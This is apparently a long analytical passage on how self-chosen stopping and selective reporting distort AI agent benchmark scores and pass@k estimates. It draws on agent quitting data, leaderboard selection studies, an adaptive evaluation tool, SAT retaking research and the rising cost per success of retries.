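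The number m again depends on the cost of an attempt and the value of a success. The searcher with a uniform prior quits after eight failures when a success is worth 9.5 times the cost of an attempt, but after three when it is worth 4.5 times the cost. On a task with p = 0.1, the same model would succeed 57 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

The damage from quitting varies greatly with the task. An agent loses a success by quitting only if its first m attempts fail and at least one of the other k − m would have succeeded. The probability of this is

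(1 − p)^m × (1 − (1 − p)^(k − m)) = (1 − p)^m − (1 − p)^k.

For m = 3 and k = 10, the loss is 38 percentage points when p = 0.1 and reaches its maximum of about 42 points when p is near 0.16. The loss is zero on an impossible task and only 0.7 points when p = 0.001, because seven more attempts would almost certainly have failed too. It is 0.1 points when p = 0.9, because the agent almost never fails its first three attempts.

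Over a whole benchmark, the loss equals the share of tasks on which the agent quits, multiplied by the average chance that its unused attempts would have solved them. The loss therefore can't be judged from the number of quits alone. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 40 are impossible for the agent and 60 have a 50% chance of being solved on each attempt. With ten attempts at each task, the agent would solve almost all of the 60. If it quits every task after three failures, it gives up on 47.5 tasks and solves 52.5 on average, a loss of more than seven. An agent that recognises the impossible tasks and quits only those gives up on 40 tasks, loses nothing and avoids hundreds of useless attempts. A score therefore needs little correction if the agent is good at judging when to quit, but may need a large one if it quits indiscriminately.

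### Agents that quit long tasks

Long tasks give agents the most freedom to stop, and agents often stop early. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Agents could submit work repeatedly during a run and were scored on their best submission so far. The agent chose to stop in 65.6 percent of runs, typically after about a third of its time budget. On a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, 77 percent of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, although its records don't show why.

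The table shows how stopping affected the AutoLab ranking. Both measures of gain count the points a model added after the first 5 percent of the time budget. One divides those points by the time the model was allowed over that period, and the other divides them by the time it actually worked. Both results are in points per full budget.

| Model | Runs ended by the agent (%) | Median share of budget used (%) | Gain per time allowed (rank) | Gain per time worked (rank) |
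|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 95 | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | 100 | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63 | 68 | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 64 | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51 | 99 | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 21 | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 21 | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank last by time allowed and first by time worked. Ranking by time worked favors them because progress is fastest at the start of a run, and these models usually stopped before it slowed down. Across all models, the average score rose at a rate of 79.7 points per full budget between 10 and 35 percent of the available time, and at 9.1 after 60 percent. For a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues also compared every model over the same early period, from 5 to 20 percent of the budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro still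 ranked first and GPT-5.5 third, so most of the reversal remained.

These models might have quit only when they had nothing left to gain, in which case their low scores would be accurate. To test this, Zheng and colleagues compared each abandoned run with runs of the same model on the same task that were still going when it ended and had scores within five points of its own. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. They may have been the more promising runs, so the comparison could overstate how much the models lost by quitting. On AutoLab, however, matching the runs more closely, including on recent progress, still gave gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points. The comparison is indirect because neither benchmark has data on agents that were made to continue when they wanted to stop.

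A further test used recorded runs to simulate starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit, with the time that was left, and keeping the best result from all the runs. This raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.3, and the order changed in 4 of the 21 pairs of models, all involving one of these two. The gain comes from using more of the available time, so it measures how much unused budget had lowered the scores, not whether fresh starts are better than longer runs. Stopping a run that was still working after 10 percent of the budget and giving the remaining time to a fresh one lowered the result by more than five points on both benchmarks.

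Zheng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report, alongside the score, the share of the budget used, the gain per unit of working time, and whether the software accepts an agent's decision to stop. The EdgeBench software doesn't accept that decision and prompts agents to keep working. Between 31 and 43 percent of each model's gains from hour 2 to hour 12 came after hour 6. An evaluator who accepted early stops would have missed some of this progress.

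### Estimating success from a self-stopped record

Often the only evidence is a self-stopped record, in which the agent chose how many attempts to make. Ordinary formulas can then go wrong even if the agent never quits after a failure. Suppose that p = 0.5 on every task, and that the agent stops at its first success or after two attempts. Half of the tasks end with one success in one attempt, a quarter with one success in two, and a quarter with two failures. Averaging each task's share of successful attempts gives

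0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625.

The true success rate is 0.5. The measured rate is higher because a task that starts with a success counts as 100% successful and gets no further attempts, while a task that starts with a failure gets another try. For k = 1, the standard pass@k estimator equals the share of successful attempts, so applying it to this record would overstate pass@1 by 12.5 percentage points.

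Dividing all successes by all attempts corrects the error here only if the tasks are equally hard. In that case, the average task has 0.75 successes in 1.5 attempts, which gives 0.5. If half the tasks always succeed and half never do, the easy ones receive one attempt each and the hard ones two, so the pooled rate is one third instead of one half. Counting only first attempts gives the correct pass@1 in both cases, since every task has exactly one first attempt.

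Pass@2 is also easy to estimate from these records. The agent either solved each task within two attempts or failed twice, so the share of tasks solved is an unbiased estimate. But if an agent fails once and quits, nobody knows what its second attempt would have produced, and more sophisticated statistics can't recover that result from the first attempt alone. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a fixed number of independent attempts, an unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k of them.

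An example with a maximum of two attempts shows what an evaluator can still conclude. Out of 100 tasks, the agent solves 30 on its first attempt. It quits 30 of the other 70 without trying again and makes a second attempt at the remaining 40, of which it solves 8. If r is the share of the 30 abandoned tasks that a second attempt would have solved, then pass@2, as a percentage of these tasks, is

30 + 8 + 30r = 38 + 30r.

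The record contains no direct information about r. Each way of scoring the agent depends on an assumption about r, whether or not the evaluator states it.

| Figure | What it assumes about the 30 abandoned tasks | Pass@2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, also the lower bound | A second attempt would have solved none of them | 38 |
| Survival-analysis estimate | A second attempt would have solved 20 percent of them, the same share as where the agent did try again | 44 |
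| Upper bound | A second attempt would have solved all of them | 68 |

Survival analysis studies how long something takes to happen when some observations end too soon. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, treats abandoned tasks as censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known. It multiplies the chances of a task remaining unsolved at each attempt. After the first attempt, 70 percent of tasks were unsolved, and of the 40 tasks that had a second attempt, 80 percent remained unsolved. An estimated 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of tasks would therefore be unsolved after two attempts, so pass@2 is 44 percent. This estimate is accurate only if quitting is unrelated to the chance that the next attempt would succeed.

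The robotics benchmark *PhAIL* (2026) uses the same estimator for the time a robot takes to place objects. If the operator stops the run or time expires, the unfinished operation counts as censored, but if the robot loses an item outside its workspace, the operation counts as one that would never have succeeded. Treating all 30 abandoned tasks in the example as censored gives 44 percent, and treating them all as permanent failures gives 38 percent. Observers can often see which description fits a robot, but a language model that announces it can't go further may be right about the task or may have stopped too soon.

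If the agent tends to quit the tasks on which another attempt is least likely to succeed, r is between 0 and 0.2 and the true pass@2 is between 38 and 44 percent. A cost-optimal searcher would quit this way when all successes are worth the same. A true pass@2 above 44 percent would mean that the agent quit tasks with better prospects than those it continued. That could happen if the agent quits whenever it wrongly believes it has finished, since this mistake might be most common on tasks where it came close.

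The upper bound of 68 percent on pass@2 requires that the agent would have solved every abandoned task on its second try after failing on the first, which is hard to believe. The bound falls to 51 percent, apart from sampling error, under the mild assumption that attempts are independent and each task's success probability stays the same. The tasks that remain after a first attempt are then on average at least as hard as the full set, so a second attempt can solve no more than 30 percent of the 70 remaining tasks. The 51 percent limit doesn't hold if the agent learns from its first attempt, because its chance of success may then rise.

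The evaluator can also find r by making a second attempt at each of the 30 abandoned tasks. Retrying a random sample of them would narrow the range of possible values for less money. Without such attempts, the evaluator can justify only a range. Agent benchmarks usually publish the raw score, which gives an agent that recognises its limits the same zero as one that tries and fails. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) criticises this convention on safety grounds, citing the finding that graders for web agents gave the same zero to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card details.

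### Developers who choose what to publish

A developer can raise a reported score by choosing which run to publish, even if every evaluation has a fixed number of attempts. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks and the system has a 50 percent chance of solving each one. The score of a single run has a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer who makes five complete runs and publishes the best will report about 56 percent on average, although the true figure is 50.

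Reporting the best of several benchmark runs differs from counting the best of several attempts at one task. If unit tests confirm that the third program works, the user has a working program to keep. A high score on the third run of a whole benchmark is partly luck, and a user who runs the same system again should expect a score of 50 percent.

Choosing between runs is not always misleading. Chen and colleagues disclosed that they reported GPT-Neo, an earlier open model, at the best of three temperature settings for each measure. For one of their own models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied attempts help when only one of many needs to succeed. Using the same temperature for both measures would have understated the model's score on one of them. Readers can allow for such a choice if they know how many options the developer tried.

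*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If the versions had been equally good and their scores had varied independently, the best of the 27 scores would have been about two standard errors above the true level. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, but any competitor could accept their main remedies. They propose permanently publishing every submitted score and setting a public limit on each company's private versions, for example three at a time.

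The 27 versions of a model are likely to be similar, which reduces the benefit of choosing between them. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that under a range of plausible correlations, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders usually know neither the number of versions nor how similar they are, so no single correction is possible. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tried with its published lead still statistically convincing. In one example, the lead is still convincing if the developer tried up to 17 versions whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.56, but not if it tried 27.

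They applied the method to 394 leads of one model over the model ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. One of the other three leads would stop being convincing if the developer had tried three or more versions. For most neighbouring models on this leaderboard, hidden selection therefore mattered little compared with ordinary sampling error, and it matters mainly when a lead looks large enough to trust.

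### Evaluators who stop when the estimate is precise

Evaluators also stop early when they already know the success rate well enough, regardless of whether the agent should keep trying. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for deciding during an evaluation whether more trials are necessary. A trial is one run of the model on one test item. Many evaluations give every item the same number of trials, which wastes money on items where the result is already clear.

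After each batch of trials, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97 percent by default), given the data and a prior. The tool stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. It also stops if the interval has almost stopped shrinking, because further trials would then add little. It applies the width rule to repeated trials of single items and to groups of items, such as one model's results on one benchmark.

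Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings that combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each test ran all of its roughly 2,000 planned trials (about 200 items with ten trials each) while the software recorded when it would have stopped. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces the tool to evaluators, recommends this "shadow mode" as a check before letting it end a test early. The tool would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. The results at the stopping point differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. An evaluation with fewer planned trials would have fewer trials to save.

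The main danger is stopping before a rare success appears. In a safety evaluation, one success at a dangerous task can matter more than hundreds of failures, but a long series of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than 1 percentage point, instead of 5, to end sampling. The rule for stopping when the interval no longer shrinks also becomes five times stricter.

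Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65 percent. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7 percent without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8 percent with it. If trials are independent, the extra trials also reduce the chance of seeing no successes at all from 46 percent to 0.3 percent. However, the test applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10 percent, whereas the default threshold is 1 percent. An estimate of 2.7 percent would not activate the safeguard at the default setting, so the tool could still stop too soon in a case like this one.

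Repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look precise can invalidate ordinary statistics. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a standard confidence interval has its stated reliability only if the evaluator chose the number of questions in advance. It recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. Pilditch relies instead on the Bayesian principle that conclusions depend on the data and the prior, not on the rule that ended the sampling. These conclusions still require a suitable statistical model. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time.

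The Bayesian principle also requires that the decision to stop depend only on recorded results. An evaluator using optstop meets this condition because the software uses only those results. An agent, however, may quit because of something the record of passes and failures leaves out, such as an error message that made the task look hopeless. Its decision then carries information about the task's difficulty, which is why the 30 abandoned tasks in the earlier example could not be ignored.

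*EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops an agent's individual runs once their final results are predictable. It makes these predictions using information that only an evaluator has, such as the reference answers and earlier runs by other agents. Unlike optstop, it replaces some outcomes with predictions, so any mistakes in the predictions become mistakes in the score.

Optstop doesn't correct for agents that quit too soon. If an agent abandons most of its runs early, the tool will give a precise estimate of the resulting low success rate. Optstop also estimates average success, not pass@k. If it stops testing an item after six trials, those trials can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@10, so an evaluator who wants pass@10 has to require at least ten trials per item.

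## Evidence from college entrance tests that can be retaken

US college admissions are the best-documented case in which people choose how many times to take a test and are judged on their best score. Students can take the SAT, a standardised entrance test, as often as their time and money allow, and most colleges count only the highest result. Two equally able students can therefore report different scores if one took the test more often.

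### Retaking as a search problem

*Retaking the SAT* (Vigdor and Clotfelter, 2003) treated the decision to retake as optimal search, using data on applicants to three selective universities. Writing in The American Prospect, Vigdor explained the problem with an imaginary dart-throwing academy. Each applicant pays $25, waits three hours on a Saturday morning and throws one dart. Anyone can repeat this, and the academy counts only the best throw. A worse throw does not lower an applicant's result, so those with enough money and free Saturdays keep throwing. Even a poor player could rank well if the other applicants lacked the money or time for as many throws.

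Shah (2026), in *College Admissions Testing and Learning about Ability*, writes out a retaking rule based on Vigdor and Clotfelter's model. Let s be the student's score so far, X the unknown score on the next test, a(s) the chance of admission with a score of s, V the value of admission and c the cost of a test. The student should take another test if

V × E[a(max(X, s)) − a(s)] > c.

This is search theory's comparison of expected gain and cost, except that points matter only if they improve the chance of admission. The average E reflects the student's possibly mistaken beliefs about X.

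Suppose a student has scored 1200 and expects to score 1150, 1200 or 1250 next time with equal probability. Another test would raise the student's best score by 16.7 points on average. If every 10 points add one percentage point to the chance of admission, and admission is worth $6,000 to the student, another test is worth $100. Retaking is therefore worthwhile if the fee and lost wages total $80, but not if they total $140. A student who values admission at only $4,000 would do better to stop even at a cost of $80. A student who wrongly believes that they can't beat 1200 would also stop. Vigdor and Clotfelter found that counting only the highest score disadvantages applicants who have high test costs, place a low value on admission or are pessimistic about their ability.

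They also ran a numerical simulation in which each test is a draw from a distribution of possible scores. According to *Higher Education*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the work, applicants in this setting always expect some benefit from another test when only the highest score counts, so whether they retake depends on the cost. Only 15 percent of the real applicants stopped after one test. Most took two or three, and a few took five or more. Applicants with richer and better-educated parents were more likely to retake than others with the same first score. This pattern fits the model but doesn't show which of the three disadvantages matters most, because income can affect costs, plans and confidence.

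### What retaking does to scores and enrolment

Students who retake the SAT may be more motivated than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups could exaggerate the benefits of retaking. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2018) avoided this problem in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, using the records of nearly 14 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014. Total scores then ran from 600 to 2400 in steps of 10, and 54 percent of the students retook the test.

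Students who had just missed a multiple of 100 retook more often than those who had just reached it. The difference averaged about one percentage point and ranged from 0.5 points at low scores to 12 points at the highest threshold. A student with 1290 is on average almost as able as one with 1300, so the near miss works like a weak lottery for retaking. If the group just below the line later does better, retaking is the likely cause. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in retaking gives the effect on students who retook because of the near miss. For example, if retaking is one percentage point more common below the line and college enrolment is 0.13 percentage points higher, retaking raises these students' enrolment by 13 percentage points.

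Goodman and colleagues used total scores to compare one complete test with another. They also measured superscores, which combine a student's best result on each section, even from different days. Most colleges use superscores.

| Students | Second total score compared with first | Final gain in superscore | Change in four-year college enrolment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +46 | +102 | +13 |
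| Lower first scores | +91 | +136 | +33 |
| Higher first scores | +22 | +84 | close to 0 |

After one retake, the average superscore rose by 88 points, nearly twice as much as the total score. Students did better on the second test, through learning or familiarity, but almost half of the superscore gain came from taking the best section scores from the two tests. The larger improvement among low scorers may be partly luck, since a low first score is more likely to come from a student having a bad day.

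Students with family incomes below $50,000 were 20.6 percentage points less likely to retake the test than high-income students, and retaking raised their four-year enrolment by 29.9 points. The product is about six points, a quarter of the enrolment gap between low- and high-income test-takers. Because students in the natural experiment took 1.4 extra tests on average, Goodman and colleagues estimate that one extra test would close between 18 and 25 percent of the gap. Equal retaking rates could close up to 10 percent of the gap among all high school graduates, about half of whom never take an entrance test.

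These estimates assume that colleges and other students would not react. If places are limited, one student's higher score can take a place from another student. In *Retaking in High Stakes Exams*, Krishna, Lychagin and Frisancho estimated a model of Turkey's university placement exam. In their model, limiting retakes benefits all applicants on average, because retakers raise the score that everyone else needs. In Chile, Frisancho, Gallegos and González found that narrowly missing a preferred program increased retaking by 44 percent and led to substantially higher scores. But the retakers graduated at the same rate as similar students, from programs with similar earnings.

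Retaking also has a limited effect on the score gap between better-off and disadvantaged students. In Goodman and colleagues' data, high-income students led by 226 points on the first test and by 250 on the superscore. Shah studied about 400,000 students in North Carolina, where every 11th grader takes the ACT, a rival of the SAT, at school for free. Of the better-off students, 55 percent also took the SAT, compared with 31 percent of disadvantaged students. The SAT gap between the two groups was 142 points on the first test and 154 on the best score, on the newer 1600-point scale. Retaking therefore accounts for a tenth or less of the gap in both data sets.

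### Students who do not search optimally

The natural experiment works only because students don't behave as the search model predicts. The cost of a test, the scores a student might get and the value of those scores normally change little between 1290 and 1300, so retaking should decline smoothly as the first score rises past 1300. The sharp drop in retaking at every round number suggests that students set themselves targets such as 1300 and pay too much attention to the leading digits. Goodman and colleagues note that this could be rational if admissions officers do the same.

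Low-income students could apply for a fee waiver covering their first two tests, yet 53 percent of those who used one for the first test never took a second. Even a free test takes up a morning, and students who start late may run out of test dates before applications are due. Given the large effect of retaking on enrolment, however, Goodman and colleagues conclude that many students underestimate or undervalue its benefits.

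Some students also seem to misinterpret lucky and unlucky scores. Shah predicted each student's ACT score from grades and earlier tests. A student who knew the distribution of possible scores would have less reason to retake the test after an unusually good result. But among students with average predicted scores, those who beat the prediction were more likely to test again. They may have taken a good result as a sign of ability and a bad one as a sign that college was out of reach, in which case bad luck discouraged the students with the most room to improve. The effect was small. A result one standard deviation above the prediction raised further testing by about two percentage points among better-off boys, and by half as much among other students. Vigdor reports the opposite pattern at the three selective universities, where retakers were more likely to have had a bad first test. Those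 applicants had already decided to apply to a selective college, while many of the North Carolina students may still have been deciding whether to go to college.

### Highest, average, latest or all scores

Vigdor proposed that colleges count either the average or the latest score, so that retaking the test could lower the score that counts. To compare the rules, suppose again that a student is equally likely to score 1150, 1200 or 1250 on any test. The student can take at most two tests, pays nothing for the second, and retakes whenever this is expected to raise the score that counts.

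| Score that counts | Expected change from retaking after 1150 | After 1200 | After 1250 | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | +50 | +17 | 0 | 1222 |
| Latest | +50 | 0 | −50 | 1217 |
| Average | +25 | 0 | −25 | 1208 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1200 |

A student who can afford only one test averages 1200 under every rule, so the other student's advantage is 22 points when the highest score counts, 17 when the latest counts and 8 when the scores are averaged. Both of Vigdor's proposals deter students who are satisfied with their first score from retaking, but neither removes the advantage, because students still retake after a bad day and stop after a good one. After a bad day, the latest-score rule gives them just as much reason to retake as the highest-score rule does. Averaging also understates the skill of students who really improve between tests, because it gives their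 old level of skill as much weight as their new one.

Vigdor cited law schools as evidence that the rule affects behaviour. Most of them averaged scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, and retaking was much less common than for the SAT. The comparison is weak because law applicants differ from high school students in many ways. A policy change offered a better test in June 2006, when the American Bar Association stopped requiring schools to report average scores and asked for the highest instead. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Kaplan claims schools count highest LSAT* (2007), 87 percent of the law schools in a survey had used averages before the change, and within months 74 percent had begun to look at the highest score. The Law School Admission Council's *LSAT Technical Reports* cover the next seven years, when about 29 percent of test-takers were repeating the test, but without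 comparable figures from before 2006 they don't show whether the new rule increased retaking.

A college can also ask for all scores and decide how to use them. *Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) analysed this policy with a theoretical model in which some students can take a test twice and others only once. Students are either strong or weak, and the college wants to admit anyone who is more likely to be strong than weak. Suppose that 40 percent are strong, that the test classifies a student correctly 80 percent of the time, and that half of each group can take it twice. The model then gives these results.

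| | Highest score only (%) | All scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong students admitted, one test available | 80 | 80 |
| Strong students admitted, two tests available | 96 | 80 |
| Weak students admitted, one test available | 20 | 20 |
| Weak students admitted, two tests available | 36 | 20 |
| Share of admitted students who are strong | 68 | 73 |

When the college sees every score, only the first one affects admission. A student who passes the first test gets in without a second. If a failure followed by a pass also led to admission, every student who failed and could retake the test would do so. The failure and the pass would then cancel out, leaving the college with its original estimate that 40 percent of students are strong. Because this is below half, the college rejects students who fail and then pass. Admission is therefore fairer and more accurate than when the college counts only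 the highest score.

The result holds only if students can't hide scores and don't improve between tests. If they do improve, ignoring the second score discards information. When students can take more than two tests, later scores sometimes matter, but Kannan and colleagues prove that full disclosure is still fairer and more accurate than the highest-score rule.

Evidence on actual college grades gives less support to these criticisms of the highest score, which Vigdor and Clotfelter, as quoted by Goodman and colleagues, called "the costliest, least accurate, and most biased" of the available rules. In *How Should Colleges Treat Multiple Admissions Test Scores?*, Mattern, Radunzel and colleagues (2018) found that four scoring rules predicted first-year grades about equally well, with correlations ranging from 0.39 for the average to 0.41 for the superscore, according to ACT (2020). Students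 who had tested more often earned better grades than their scores predicted, and this error was smallest with the superscore. However, LSAC found that the average score was the best predictor for law students who had retaken the LSAT.

The superscore may predict college grades well because it partly measures persistence and family resources, which help students both to retake tests and to do well in college. That would make it useful to an admissions office but a poor measure of ability alone.

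### How far the comparison with AI holds

Students choose whether to retake the SAT, pay for it themselves and can learn between tests. Someone else usually orders an AI model's runs, and each run can start from an identical state. Standard pass@k scores every model on the same number of attempts, so it avoids the main unfairness of the SAT, as would requiring every student to take the test the same number of times. The unfairness remains if a system controls when it stops retrying.

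Students also improve between tests, whereas a model that starts afresh each time gains only from picking the best of its varying attempts. A lucky SAT score misleads a college about how a student will perform later, but a program that passes reliable tests is useful even if the model produced it by luck.

Even when fee waivers made the tests free, students did not retake them equally often. The AutoLab results showed a similar pattern in agents that decide for themselves when to stop: giving them a generous retry budget does not ensure that they use it equally. An evaluator who wants equal numbers of attempts has to require them.

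Full disclosure would also be a useful rule for developers who choose which benchmark runs to publish. Colleges can enforce this rule because testing companies keep the records. A developer that tests its own model may have the only record of its failed runs, so full disclosure would be hard to verify unless an outside evaluator ran the tests or logged every run.

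## What each additional success costs

An evaluator who gives every system the same number of attempts still has to choose that number. Each extra attempt usually brings fewer successes than the one before, even if the system and the price of an attempt stay the same, because the easy tasks are solved first and the hard ones remain. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculates how quickly this raises the price of a success and measures the increase in recorded runs of AI agents.

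Huang studies the simplest kind of retry. After a failure, the software restores the original instructions and files, and the agent starts again with no information about what went wrong. Retrying stops at the first verified success or at a cap, the maximum number of attempts per task.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that an agent solves easy tasks with probability 0.9 and hard tasks with probability 0.1. Each attempt costs c. On 100 tasks, the first attempt solves 45 easy ones and 5 hard ones on average. Of the 50 failures, 45 are hard tasks. A second attempt at these 50 tasks costs 50c and solves only 9. The agent has now solved 59 tasks for 150c, so the cost per success has risen from 2c to about 2.54c.

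If every task had a success probability of 0.5, the first attempt would also solve 50 tasks. The second would solve 25 more, bringing the total to 75 successes for 150c, which is still 2c per success. The cost per success therefore rises because tasks differ in difficulty, not because retrying is expensive in itself.

The cost per success is an average over all successes, including the cheap early ones. The marginal cost of a success is the extra spending from one more attempt, divided by the extra successes it brings. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the second attempt adds 9 successes for 50c, or 5.56c each.

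| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved (%) | Spending per task | Cost per success | Marginal cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1.00c | 2.00c | 2.00c |
| 2 | 59.0 | 1.50c | 2.54c | 5.56c |
| 3 | 63.5 | 1.91c | 3.01c | 9.11c |
| 4 | 67.2 | 2.28c | 3.39c | 9.89c |
| No limit | 100 | 5.56c | 5.56c | approaches 10c |

By the fourth attempt, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, so an extra success costs nearly 10c, the average cost of solving a hard task.

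### Deriving the increase

Let p be the success probability of a task chosen at random, and let G be the average number of attempts the agent makes at that task when the cap is K. The agent makes attempt r + 1 only if the first r attempts failed, so

G = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(K − 1).

Multiplying by p gives pG = 1 − (1 − p)^K, the probability that the agent solves the task within K attempts. Averaged over all tasks, the share solved is therefore E[pG] and the spending per task is cE[G]. With a single attempt, the cost per success is c/E[p]. Dividing the cost per success under cap K by this amount gives the ratio

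R = E[p] × E[G] / E[pG].

The covariance of p and G, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is E[pG] − E[p] × E[G]. Substituting it into the ratio gives

R = 1 − Cov(p, G) / E[pG].

Tasks with a low p receive more attempts, so the covariance is negative and R is greater than 1. Huang calls this increase the retry tax. It is zero only if all tasks have the same success probability.

With a cap of two, G = 2 − p, so the covariance is −Var(p). This gives R = 1 + Var(p)/pass@2. In the example, every p is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16. R is then 1 + 0.16/0.59, or 1.27, which raises the cost per success from 2c to 2.54c.

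The marginal cost of attempt r is c/μ, where μ is the average success probability of the tasks that reach it. A task with probability p survives a failed attempt with probability 1 − p, so the average among the survivors is E[p(1 − p)]/E[1 − p]. This simplifies to

new μ = μ − Var(p)/(1 − μ),

where the variance is that of the tasks that reached attempt r. In the example, μ falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18, and c/0.18 is 5.56c. Since a variance can't be negative, μ never rises and the marginal cost never falls. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example of learning from failure, attempt r has a marginal cost of (r + 1)c.

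These results assume that each task's success probability stays the same, that attempts at a given task are independent, that every attempt costs the same, and that a reliable verifier reports the result before the next attempt. They don't cover agents that learn from their failures, whose chances of success may improve. The retry tax is larger when attempts at hard tasks cost more than attempts at easy ones, and smaller when agents fail at hard tasks quickly and cheaply.

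### The retry tax in recorded runs

Huang measured the retry tax in three existing sets of results, each with several independent runs per task. The largest contains the SWE-bench Verified runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, with ten attempts per task for each of 12 configurations. Huang gave every attempt in this set the same cost. The second comes from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and covers four configurations of Claude and GPT-5.2 with four attempts each at 164 airline and telecom tasks. The third contains four attempts by GPT-5, working with the agent software OpenHands, at each SWE-bench Verified task. It comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of token use by coding agents. The second and third sets record each attempt's cost in dollars.

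To estimate the effect of a cap, Huang took every possible order of a task's recorded attempts, stopped each order at its first success or at the cap, and averaged the results. This method gives the same share of tasks solved as the standard pass@k estimate, and it counts only the attempts a user would have paid for.

| Set of runs | Configurations | Tasks | Increase in cost per success, four attempts against one (%) | 95% interval |
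|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 500 | 77 | 71 to 85 |
| τ²-bench | 4 | 164 | 24 | 15 to 33 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 1 | 500 | 90 | 79 to 102 |

The first two increases are medians across configurations. The first and third sets use the same 500 tasks, so they are not independent confirmations.

The OpenHands results show the price of each step.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved (%) | Spending per task | Cost per success | Marginal cost of a success |
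|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7 | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1 | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5 | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0 | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Most of the increase comes from falling success rates. The first attempt solved 59.7 percent of tasks, while the second solved about 16 percent of those that remained, the third 7 percent and the fourth 5 percent. Retries also cost slightly more, about 48 cents each compared with 42 cents for a first attempt, because the tasks that agents failed tended to be more expensive. When Huang replaced every cost with the overall average, the increase in cost per success at four attempts fell from 90 percent to about 75 percent.

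The $10.14 figure is less certain than the others. With four recorded runs per task, a fourth attempt can add a success only on tasks the agent solved exactly once, and the gain of 1.5 percentage points implies only about 30 such tasks. Huang gives no margin of error for these marginal costs. For τ²-bench, some of the random resamples of tasks used to calculate margins of error contained no successes on the last attempt, which left that attempt's marginal cost undefined.

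If attempts have equal costs, a published pass@k curve already contains the information needed to calculate spending. The average number of attempts per task under a cap of K is

1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + … + (1 − pass@(K − 1)),

because the agent makes each further attempt only on the tasks it hasn't yet solved. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, using the R2E-Gym tools, solved 34.4 percent of tasks with one attempt and 52.9 percent with five. The first attempt therefore costs 2.9 attempts per success. Since pass@k rises by less with each attempt, the two figures also imply that successes added by attempts two to five cost between 11 and 13 attempts each.

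### Choosing a cap

Suppose every success is worth V. Attempt r is worth allowing if its marginal cost is at most V. If marginal costs never fall from one attempt to the next, the best cap is the last attempt that meets this condition. If they can fall, for example because an agent learns from its mistakes, a third attempt may be worthwhile even when the second is not, so the user has to compare the total gain under every cap.

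The table applies this rule to the OpenHands results. Each figure is the value of the successes minus all spending, per task.

| Value of a success | Cap of 1 | Cap of 2 | Cap of 3 | Cap of 4 | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.78 | $0.71 | $0.60 | $0.47 | 1 |
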